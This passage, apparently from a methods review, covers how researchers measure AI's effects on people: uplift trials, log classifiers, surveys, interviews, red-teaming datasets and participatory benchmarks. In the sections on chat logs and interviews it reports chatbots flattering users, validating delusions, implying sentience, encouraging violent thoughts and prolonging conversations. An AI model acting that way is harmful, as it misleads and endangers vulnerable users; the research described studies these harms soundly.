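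METR, which ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The following February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. The second trial also paid $50 an hour, down from $150, which made it easier to refuse.

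The first trial had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant recalls not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving all participants the same fixed tasks. It has also used a questionnaire, in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR (2026) gives reasons to doubt that such speedups are as large as reported. Of all the groups examined, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured.

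### Difficulties and proposed remedies

These problems are common in uplift research. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. The experts discussed 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Only one of the experts worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers run their own trials.

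The table groups the difficulties by the kind of validity each mainly threatens. Paskov and colleagues present the remedies as early ideas that still need testing.

| Difficulty | Validity threatened | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic tasks | Construct | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Unclear choice of comparison | Construct | Agreed conventions for control groups |
| Models that change mid-study | Construct, internal | Fixed model versions |
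| Control groups that use AI anyway | Internal | Restricted devices, monitoring, amnesties |
| Participants who know they have AI | Internal, external | Statistical checks afterwards |
| Uneven skill with AI | Internal, external | Measuring skill, training participants |
| Stand-ins for the people of interest | External | Staggered roll-outs |
| Secrecy | External | Different levels of access to reports |
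| Results that age | External | Clear records of versions and baselines |

Researchers have to simplify a dangerous activity before they can study it, which can weaken a trial's construct validity. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory, so their trial did not test whether a novice could set one up. A shared library of tasks would let several organisations split the cost of designing better ones, and outside specialists could judge beforehand how closely each task resembles the real activity. The tasks would have to stay out of training data, since a model trained on them would appear more helpful than it is.

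Researchers also need to define "without AI" carefully now that search engines show AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries, which isolates the effect of AI but compares AI users with people who have fewer tools than an ordinary internet user in 2026. Researchers could agree on standard comparisons for common situations and state which earlier tools the AI is supposed to replace.

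A developer can update a chatbot during a study without telling anyone, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a clinical trial. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests while its name stayed the same. If some participants get the new version before others, they no longer receive the same treatment, which weakens the study's internal validity. If everyone in the AI group gets it at once, the comparison with the control group can still be fair, but the result describes a mixture of models.

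The laboratory trial had the second kind of change. Hong and colleagues gave the whole AI group access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end of the trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, so the 5.2% success rate can't be attributed to any one model. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version for the length of a study, but participants in a long trial would then be using a model that the public had already abandoned.

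**Internal validity.** Control groups can often get access to AI. Shen and Tamkin found that a third of their control group used it against the rules. Hong and colleagues blocked it on the devices they handed out, but four of their 76 control participants still admitted occasionally using AI to study. Researchers can encourage such admissions by promising at the end of a trial that people who confess will still be paid. They can then check whether the result holds without those people. Participants may also pass on what they learned from AI to the control group, so it helps to keep the groups apart.

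Participants in these trials know whether they have AI, because researchers can't give the control group a placebo chatbot. Those who have AI may try harder, or may trust it and check less. Hong and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both used graders who didn't know which group had produced the work, which lets graders judge it impartially. Blinding the graders doesn't remove the effect of participants' expectations, but those expectations are arguably part of how people use AI in real life.

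**External validity.** Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and persistence differ. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a written character to play, which may help with planning but can't give them an attacker's determination. Paskov and colleagues suggest learning from staggered roll-outs, in which a company gives a new product to some customers before others. If the order depends on something like server capacity, those still waiting form a natural control group. This works well for studying lawyers or programmers at work, but it helps little with research on misuse, where the shortage of suitable participants is most serious.

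Skill with AI is easier to account for, because researchers can measure it at the start, balance it between the groups and report results separately for experienced users. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. A more practised group might have benefited more from the AI.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge a trial. One expert complained that developers often leave out of their reports whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Developers could give full details to vetted reviewers and publish a version without the dangerous parts. The published version could usually still include the time allowed for the task, the number of participants and the rules for the control group.

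Results also become outdated quickly. Four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and a comparable trial with 2026 models does not yet appear to be public. The organiser who wrote METR's post on the trial proposes a large trial about every six months, with benchmarks to check the models released in between. This is sensible for models that a developer can restrict after release, but it offers little protection for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies if the next trial reveals a danger.

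### What a null result rules out

A trial usually tests only one or a few of the methods an attacker could use, and an attacker needs only one that works. Finding no uplift on one pathway therefore does not rule out uplift on others. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues stressed this point, because researchers have to narrow the possible pathways to study anything at all.

In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues had non-experts write plans in four domains and specialists grade them. The researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. If they had tested only the other three domains, they might have wrongly concluded that the model was no help with any such weapon.

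The design also separated two ways of using a model. One group wrote its plans with the model from the start, and another wrote plans without it and revised them with its help on a second day. A model that is poor at helping people write plans could still be good at helping them revise. However, nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day could be partly due to the extra time.

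Results for one kind of attacker also may not apply to another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that a lone amateur may gain information but still lack practical skill, while an organised group can divide the work and make more use of the same information. The laboratory trial studied novices working alone, so it provides little direct evidence about a team of trained biologists.

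A null result can still be informative about several pathways if they all depend on the same difficult step. If novices can't learn basic laboratory work from a chatbot, every plan that needs such work becomes less likely to succeed. The organiser writing for METR similarly argues that the trial is relevant to other threats because models' scores in different fields tend to rise together. That is reasonable if the trial was large enough to detect an important effect, but the laboratory trial was not.

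### Measuring how much and explaining how

Bo and colleagues criticise uplift studies for measuring how much AI changes performance but seldom explaining how. They argue that these trials follow machine learning in relying on controlled conditions and average effects, and make little use of what social scientists know about realistic studies. Paskov and colleagues partly agree, since they also find that uplift researchers draw too little on fields such as medicine and psychology.

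Predicting how much better models will help novices in the laboratory requires knowing why the novices fail, which the success rate alone doesn't show. A more accurate model could help a great deal if they fail because the current model gives them wrong information, but it may help much less if they fail because their hands are unsteady.

The two main trials did more to explain their results than this criticism suggests. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, interviewed the developers and examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, including the developers' excessive optimism about AI and the unreliability of the AI, whose suggestions they accepted less than 44% of the time. The trial was also more realistic than the criticism implies, because the developers did their own work in it. Hong and colleagues read participants' conversations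 with the models and found that the models often gave wrong technical details on one of the harder tasks. On the one task where the researchers checked, participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed.

Bo and colleagues are still right that random assignment supports the estimate of the total effect but not the explanations for it, which rest on comparisons the researchers made afterwards. Becker and colleagues call their own analysis of causes speculative. Researchers could test an explanation by building it into the next trial, for example by giving one group a model and another group the same model with an expert who corrects its mistakes. Interviews with participants can suggest which explanations are worth testing.

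## Chat logs, surveys and records from real use

People in an experiment mostly use AI because a researcher asked them to. In the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required five. Researchers need chat logs, surveys or workplace records to learn how people use AI for their own reasons.

Records of real use can also cover months or years. A company with millions of users will have some who suffer rare and serious harm, which most trials are too small to detect.

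Observational studies lack a randomly assigned comparison group. Researchers can adjust for measured differences between heavy and light users, such as age, but not for unmeasured ones.

### Classifying conversations without reading them

Companies have too many conversations for staff to read, and reading them would invade users' privacy. They can instead use a language model to check each conversation for something specific, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey" or another pet name. Researchers see only the model's output, which is yes, no or unsure.

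*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab applied 25 such classifiers to more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Five broad classifiers tested for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, dependence, compulsive use and doubts about self-worth. The more specific ones, such as the question about pet names, ran only if a related broad classifier gave a positive result. This greatly reduced the computing needed, but the specific classifiers could not detect anything that the broad ones had failed to flag. The researchers linked the results to account identifiers, so they could follow a person over time without storing what that person wrote.

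*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai. A small model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". A model then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could learn what happened in them without seeing anyone's messages.

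Classifiers make mistakes. They can take role-play for a sincere statement, or miss somebody who refers to suicide only in euphemisms. False alarms matter most when the harm is rare. If p is the share of conversations that contain the harm, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are correct = s·p / [s·p + f·(1 − p)]

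Suppose 100 in every 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms, so fewer than half of its roughly 190 flags will be correct.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, could check for false alarms because users had shared their chat logs. Two researchers reread every message the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. Without this check, they would have reported 62% more violent messages than they could confirm. However, rereading only the flagged messages does not reveal any that the model missed.

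Long conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. When Phang and colleagues analysed conversations from the trial, they marked a whole conversation if even one message was flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, a conversation of 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). People who talk for longer would then seem more emotional than they are. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it.

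Both companies compared their classifiers with other evidence, but the checks were fairly lenient. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This counts a human rating of moderate and a model rating of severe as a match, although the main results depend on that distinction. Phang and colleagues tested their classifiers on a small set of examples, then compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users. People who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is evidence that the classifiers measure something real, but it does not show how often they are wrong.

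### Patterns in the logs

Phang and colleagues compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users. Heavy users were those who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Heavy users showed more emotional signs on every classifier, and the share of their conversations containing pet names was more than twice as large.

Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The signs were common only in roughly the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across the platform would have hidden this group almost completely. Over three months, conversations became more emotional for a small number of heavy users, but not for most. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

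Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call disempowerment, which occurs when a conversation leads somebody to believe something false, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. In some conversations, Claude repeatedly agreed with users who believed that relatives or government agencies were following them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for people who seemed to send them unchanged.

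A severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that even at this low rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carry this risk. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

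These figures measure the risk of harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret. That is probably right, but 0.018% is about 270 conversations out of 1.5 million, and even a tiny rate of false positives could account for many of them.

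Users gave the risky conversations more positive ratings than average. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery had a similar result, so the preference does not seem to be limited to the laboratory. Moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated. The models may have got worse, but different people may also have started giving ratings.

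Moore and colleagues studied far fewer people in much more detail, collecting 391,562 messages from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many of the 19 were members of a support group. All 19 logs contained signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief in having invented faster-than-light travel. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The chatbots implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and when users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in about a third of cases. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, now an old model.

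No trial could have produced this evidence, and it is enough to show that chatbots sometimes respond dangerously to people in crisis. It does not show which chatbot behaviors caused the delusions, because everyone in the study reported harm. Chatbots might claim to be sentient just as often with heavy users who remain well. Researchers could test this with a case-control study, collecting logs from such users and comparing the two groups.

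The logs also leave the direction of causation unclear. After a message that expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. These messages may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to express romantic interest.

### A survey of young people

Researchers can use surveys to reach people whose chat logs they don't have, and to ask about the rest of those people's lives. In 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

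About 93% of the participants had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all the others used AI companions, at least three-quarters of the companion users must have had such a friendship, so the common picture of companion users as friendless is wrong for most of them.

The link between companion use and loneliness could mean that companions make teenagers lonelier or that lonely teenagers seek them out. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also leave a teenager lonely and with more time for chatbots. Gallup's researchers say their findings can't distinguish between these explanations. The large sample makes it unlikely that the link is due to chance, but surveying even more people at a single point in time wouldn't show which explanation is right.

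Each explanation predicts something different in a study with a better design.

| Explanation | If researchers survey the same people repeatedly | If researchers assign companion use by chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI companions cause loneliness | Loneliness rises after people start using one | People given a companion become lonelier |
| Lonely people seek AI companions | Loneliness rises before people start using one | No difference |
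| Something else causes both | Both rise after the other event | No difference |

A trial alone could show whether companions make people lonely, but finding no difference would leave the other two explanations open. Combining the designs would be best. Researchers could recruit young people who do not use a companion, offer one to a randomly chosen half, and survey everybody regularly for a year. However, an ethics committee might reasonably object to giving 15-year-olds a product the researchers suspect harms them.

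Asking existing users to stop avoids that objection. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. Participants taking the longer break also saw more people in person during it. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

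This is moderately good evidence that AI use can make people lonelier, but it is of little use for judging AI companions, because 84.4% of the participants mainly used AI to be productive. An experiment at the University of British Columbia tested something closer to companionship. *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026) reports that students' loneliness fell by about 9% when they talked with other students and by 2% when they talked with a chatbot. A chatbot may therefore help less than a person does without making anyone lonelier, unless it replaces time with people.

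### Skill before and after AI arrived

Many workplaces already record how well people do their jobs, so researchers can look for a change after they adopt AI. The best-known example concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues tested whether doctors who were used to this help would find fewer adenomas without it.

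*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study that used records from four Polish centres. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and others in the three months after. The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 10.5 points.

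This matters more to patients than a quiz score, and the doctors were treating real people. They had also used AI for up to three months, whereas the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment on coding skill had it for at most 35 minutes. But anything else that changed around the time the centres introduced AI could have affected the result. If the patients in the later months were younger, for example, they probably had fewer adenomas to find. The review mentions such changes in the mix of patients, as well as seasonal variation and longer-term trends. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several factors, but they could adjust only for what the records contained.

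Centres that did not introduce AI would have provided a useful comparison. Researchers could then subtract the change at those centres from the change at the centres with AI:

effect = (after − before, with AI introduced) − (after − before, without it)

If detection had also fallen by four points where nobody used AI, only two of the six points would be left to explain. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups of centres would have followed the same trend without AI. The Polish result is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but it does not establish that AI made the doctors less skilled. Researchers have begun to plan such studies in advance. One example is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a prospective trial with doctors at different levels of experience.

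Clinical records can also reveal harms that nobody set out to measure. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, reviewed psychiatrists' notes and identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The notes record what a trained clinician thought at the time, but they would not mention chatbots if the psychiatrist never asked about them.

### Incident databases

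Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, often from news stories. They can show that a kind of harm has happened at least once, and several similar reports can alert researchers to a problem no benchmark covers. The reports are also a good source of realistic test scenarios.

Databases of news stories cannot show how common a harm is, because they contain neither the number of people harmed nor the number who used the system. Most harm goes unreported, and a death is much more likely to reach the news than a teenager's gradual loss of interest in friends. Slow harms, such as losing a skill, may never produce an event to report.

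Trends in the number of reports are unreliable for the same reason. In November 2025, for instance, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that included claims of dependency, delusions and suicide. A database that dated incidents by when they became public would show a sudden increase in harm, even though the events had happened earlier. A report also does not establish that the AI system caused the harm, and a court may take years to decide whether it did.

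Moore and colleagues suggest that companies share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities. They want the records to include borderline cases, where someone's use looked worrying but no one reported harm, because these could reveal early warning signs. Such records would be much better than news reports, since companies also know how many people use their products. But they would still leave out most harm that happens after a user closes the chat.

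### Logs and an experiment on the same product

Phang and colleagues' project also included Fang and colleagues' trial. The researchers ran the same classifiers on conversations from both, so readers can compare observational and experimental findings about the same product.

| | ChatGPT users' own conversations | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose text or voice | The user | The researchers, by chance |
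| Emotional signs in voice compared with text | 3 to 10 times as common on most classifiers | No clear increase in users' messages, and fewer in the chatbot's |
| Heaviest users | More emotional signs and slightly more attachment | More dependence and less contact with people |

In both studies, a small group of people accounted for much of the emotional conversation, and those who used ChatGPT most showed more signs of dependence. This agreement makes it more likely that the pattern is real. But the trial's participants chose how long to talk, so on this question the trial was observational too, and the agreement is weaker evidence of cause than it seems.

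People who had less contact with others at the start of the trial went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09), so part of the link is probably due to such people choosing to talk for longer. Longer use was also associated with a decline in contact over the month (r = −0.22), which starting differences alone don't explain. But an event during the month, such as a break-up, could have led people both to withdraw from others and to talk to ChatGPT.

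In nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most emotional signs were far more common in voice than in text, but the difference largely disappeared when the researchers randomly assigned voice or text. A developer with only the logs might have concluded that voice makes people emotional. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The same person may also type when they need help with a spreadsheet and talk when they want company, which would produce the same pattern.

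The trial also has weaknesses that could hide a real effect of voice. Participants could not pick the voice they liked, and two-thirds had to discuss assigned topics. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study, and most of those did little more than the required minimum. Phang and colleagues expect that such conditions reduced emotional use, because people usually choose it themselves. A fairer test of whether voice affects the users most at risk would recruit people who already talk to ChatGPT for company and randomly assign half of them to type for a month.

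## Interviews, fieldwork and participatory studies

Phang and colleagues' logs showed that a small number of heavy ChatGPT users became more emotional over three months, but not why. Asking such users is one way to find out. Qualitative researchers interview people, observe them or have them keep diaries, and analyse the results mainly as text rather than as scores. This is most useful for learning how a harm happens, what the people affected consider harmful, and what evaluators have not thought to measure.

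In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a man who had built a romantic companion in ChatGPT told the researchers that OpenAI had "lobotomized" her when it withdrew GPT-4o. An evaluator comparing replies from the old and new models might well prefer the new one, and would have no reason to ask how the change affected people attached to the old one.

### How an interview study works

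Most interview studies use purposive sampling, which means choosing participants for what they can tell the researchers. Vecchione and colleagues wanted people who used chatbots for their mental or emotional health at least once a week. They recruited 18 adults in the United States through flyers, a TikTok video and community networks, and chose them to vary in age, gender and race. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys suggesting that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, so a random sample of 18 would have included about two such people.

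A semi-structured interview covers a set list of topics but lets the interviewer follow up on unexpected answers. Researchers often stop recruiting when further interviews add no new themes, a point they call saturation. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) reports reaching it within 18 one-hour interviews.

The researchers then code the transcripts. They label each relevant passage, for instance "could not afford therapy", and group the labels into themes. Ideally, at least two people code some of the same material separately and compare the results. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

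κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means two coders agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. If they agree on 90% of passages but would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.10 / 0.20, or 0.5. Some teams discuss their disagreements until they settle them and do not report kappa.

Careful researchers also look for people who do not fit a theme, because these cases show where the theme stops applying. Many of Vecchione and colleagues' participants kept using chatbots despite knowing the risks, but one had learned how companion apps manipulate people who try to say goodbye, and had begun to avoid those apps.

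### People who rely on chatbots

Vecchione and colleagues ran their study over six months. All 18 participants gave a long first interview, eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a final interview.

Most participants began using a chatbot for work, study or planning and gradually turned to it for emotional support with relationships and distress, a change the researchers call "relational drift". Several had stopped therapy because of the cost or other barriers, and some did not want to burden their friends. They valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged. But some sessions lasted four hours, and participants complained that the chatbot kept asking questions when they wanted to stop. One described something like withdrawal after cutting down.

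These accounts should affect how evaluators interpret questionnaires about dependence. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night because a therapist costs $200 is in a different position from someone who cancels plans with friends to talk to one, though both would report heavy use.

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said using chatbots had detached them from reality. They too had often started with practical tasks. Many went on to develop technical projects or sweeping theories with a chatbot that strongly validated their ideas, and several came to believe the chatbot was sentient. Some contacted outsiders about their work or tried to patent it, and some lost sleep or money. Yang and colleagues' poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), quotes a participant who refuses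 to give up chatbots because they are too useful for work.

The two teams found a similar shift from practical to personal use in different groups of people, which makes it more likely that the shift is real. However, both recruited only people who had already made that shift, so neither study shows how often practical use becomes emotional. Yang and colleagues also recruited from an online community for people with these experiences, whose members may have learned to tell their stories in similar ways.

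Vecchione and colleagues go further than their interviews allow when they blame products designed to keep people engaged. Participants can report that a chatbot would not let them have the last word, but they can't know why its developer trained it that way. Internal company documents would be better evidence of the motive, and an experiment that varied how chatbots end conversations could test the effect on users.

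### Fieldwork in workplaces

People do not always notice or admit how they use AI. *Configuration Work* (2025) found that many employees hide or play down their use when their employer discourages it. The researchers therefore met workers, typically over six to eight months, in a studio away from the workplace, where the workers could speak more openly.

In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a study of software developers at small Italian firms, the researchers interviewed 12 people and returned about two months later for fieldwork. They looked through developers' chat histories with them and noted informal conversations in the office. The person who wrote a prompt can explain what it was for and what they did with the answer, which logs can fail to show. The researchers also presented findings from the earlier interviews to the developers for correction, a step known as member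 checking.

Researchers can do fieldwork without an employer's help. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a researcher spent two years studying Amazon warehouse workers under algorithmic management, in which software helps assign and monitor work. The researcher observed workers' online communities, read union documents, attended a union event and interviewed workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states. Such sources can reveal problems that a company would not publish, though workers who join online groups or unions may have more complaints than others.

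### How definitions of harm enter a red-teaming test

Interviews can also show how researchers make technical tests. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who work with red-teaming datasets, the collections of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful replies. They identified 107 suitable people and invited 76, starting with those whose datasets and papers had the most downloads and citations. Of the 22 who accepted, 12 had created their own datasets and 10 had reused existing ones.

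People who reused a dataset usually adopted its categories of harm and seldom questioned them. Others decided for themselves what to include. One chose mostly prompts about illegal activity, which seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another collected examples of social stigma but kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a popular dataset, because they disagreed with the labels.

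Nineteen of the 22 tested only single exchanges. Many had not considered which groups, such as teenagers or older people, would be harmed, and none had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

Yu and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks cover only predefined risks, and these interviews help explain how those risks are chosen. Their definitions may come from an older dataset or from one researcher's sense of what matters, and a reader can't tell which from a pass rate. But 15 of the 22 participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study is weak evidence about red teams inside the leading AI companies.

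### What ten interviews can show

A study of ten people can't show how common a harm is, and critics often object that it proves nothing at all. If three of ten randomly chosen users reported a harm, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. With purposive sampling, even that range doesn't apply, because the researchers chose people likely to have something to report.

Ten interviews are much better for discovering that an experience exists. If a share p of a group has had it, the chance that n randomly chosen members include at least one such person is

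1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of the group with the experience | 10 interviews | 18 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 60% |
| 1% | 10% | 17% |

A small study will probably include someone with a fairly common experience but may easily miss a rare one. Saturation is therefore limited evidence that a study has found everything, since 18 interviews without a new theme do not rule out a harm that affects one user in a hundred. Researchers can improve their chances of finding rare harms by seeking out people likely to have experienced them.

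One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. A researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues similarly said that careful work with ten people can teach a lot if the questions are right. But it is hard to decide how much of a participant's account to accept. People usually report accurately what they felt and roughly when, but are less reliable about what caused it. The experienced programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial, for example, believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Independent records help researchers check such accounts. Moore and colleagues report that interviews with many of the people in their study matched the chat logs, and that journalists had confirmed some of the events.

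Researchers can then use the categories from such accounts in larger studies. Chandra et al. (2025) analysed survey responses from 283 people and developed a taxonomy of psychological risks. According to Moore and colleagues, it lists 21 harmful effects, including existential crises and reminders of past trauma. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) includes a questionnaire that asks relatives and others close to an affected person whether that person had said the AI was conscious, alive or real, and whether the person had withdrawn from other people. The questionnaire also has an open question about changes in behaviour, so that respondents can report things the researchers did not expect.

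### From an account to an automated test

A participant in Yang and colleagues' study said the chatbot was "planting seeds of grandiosity, uniqueness, and how I'm special". To test for this behaviour, evaluators need a definition that other people can apply to a chatbot's replies. Moore and colleagues had already found the same behaviour in their logs and defined it as a chatbot attributing grand significance to something, such as the user's ideas.

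They wrote this definition as part of a list of behaviours, which they cut from 53 to 28 after repeated reading and discussion. Each behaviour had examples of messages that did and did not fit it. On a sample of 560 messages, human coders agreed with one another moderately well (kappa 0.613), and a language model applying the definitions agreed with them almost as well (0.566).

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, turned 16 of the 28 behaviours into an automated test. They took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 users and had newer models write replies in place of the original chatbot's. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for each behaviour tested, and a cutoff turned the score into yes or no. A model's result is then

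share showing the behaviour = replies at or above the cutoff / all replies tested

Flattering behaviours, including claims of grand significance, appeared in 62.2% of the original replies and about 21% of those from gpt-5.4. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers had selected passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o had produced most of the original replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same passages, its rate was only 35.5%. Comparing gpt-5.4 with this lower rate is fairer and still shows a substantial improvement.

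The test also showed that the length of a conversation matters. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, a model's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. But the users in these transcripts could not react to the new replies, so the test cannot show whether a better model would have stopped anyone's delusion from growing.

As with manipulative replies, counting such behaviours does not measure harm. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 conversations from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, donated by 110 adults. They found signs of emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the chatbot on important decisions, in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5%. Some harm probably went unseen, since many of the chat histories with usable dates covered only a few hours. Even so, a developer who treated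 every sign of reliance as harm would intervene with many people who may be doing fine.

### Can researchers make interviews say what they want?

Another of Bo and colleagues' interviewees, a technical researcher, thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Technical researchers tend to be less familiar with these methods, but the worry is reasonable. A researcher can choose participants who are likely to agree, ask leading questions, or quote only the most dramatic person.

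Researchers can make interview findings more reliable by publishing their questions and coding rules, having a second person code the transcripts, reporting contrary cases and letting participants correct the findings. They can also check what participants say against documents. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues read each participant's published work before the interview and asked about specific decisions, so that participants would be less likely to describe an idealised version of what they did.

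Each safeguard has limits. Two coders from the same team may share assumptions. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues all trained in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, and they conclude that red teaming needs more researchers from that field. They disclose their training, and the conclusion may well be right, but a second coder with the same background was unlikely to challenge it. Participants who check the findings may be too polite to object, or may object to something true but unflattering. Outsiders often cannot repeat the analysis because researchers withhold full transcripts that could identify the people in them.

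Quantitative results can be manipulated too. The rule for excluding participants in Liu and colleagues' first experiment on fractions probably made the harm from AI assistance look larger than it was. Readers could spot this because the paper reported how many people each group had lost. Preregistration and shared data also make quantitative work easier for outsiders to check, so the objection is partly right. A striking finding from interviews deserves more confidence once a different team, preferably one that expected a different answer, has found it too.

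### Participatory research

In participatory research, the people affected help decide what to study or what counts as harm. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, used this approach at Microsoft to build a safety test for AI replies to and about disabled people. In five one-hour online workshops, more than 100 people with disabilities described failures they had encountered. Disabled contributors then helped refine the list of harm categories over five working sessions and could veto any they did not recognise as a meaningful harm.

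The final list has 12 categories, including pity and advice to hide one's disability. The team wrote 175 prompts to test for them, and nearly half were ordinary questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. One model advised touching the hot pan. A filter for toxic language would miss that answer, as well as the reply to a Deaf person who asked about careers and got a list of jobs that Deaf people can do.

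Four evaluators with experience of disability judged 525 replies from three models, two evaluators to each reply. After a fifth person settled the disagreements, 23.6% of the replies counted as harmful. Microsoft's own model, Phi-4, had the lowest rate, at 16.0%, though the evaluators did not know which model had written which reply.

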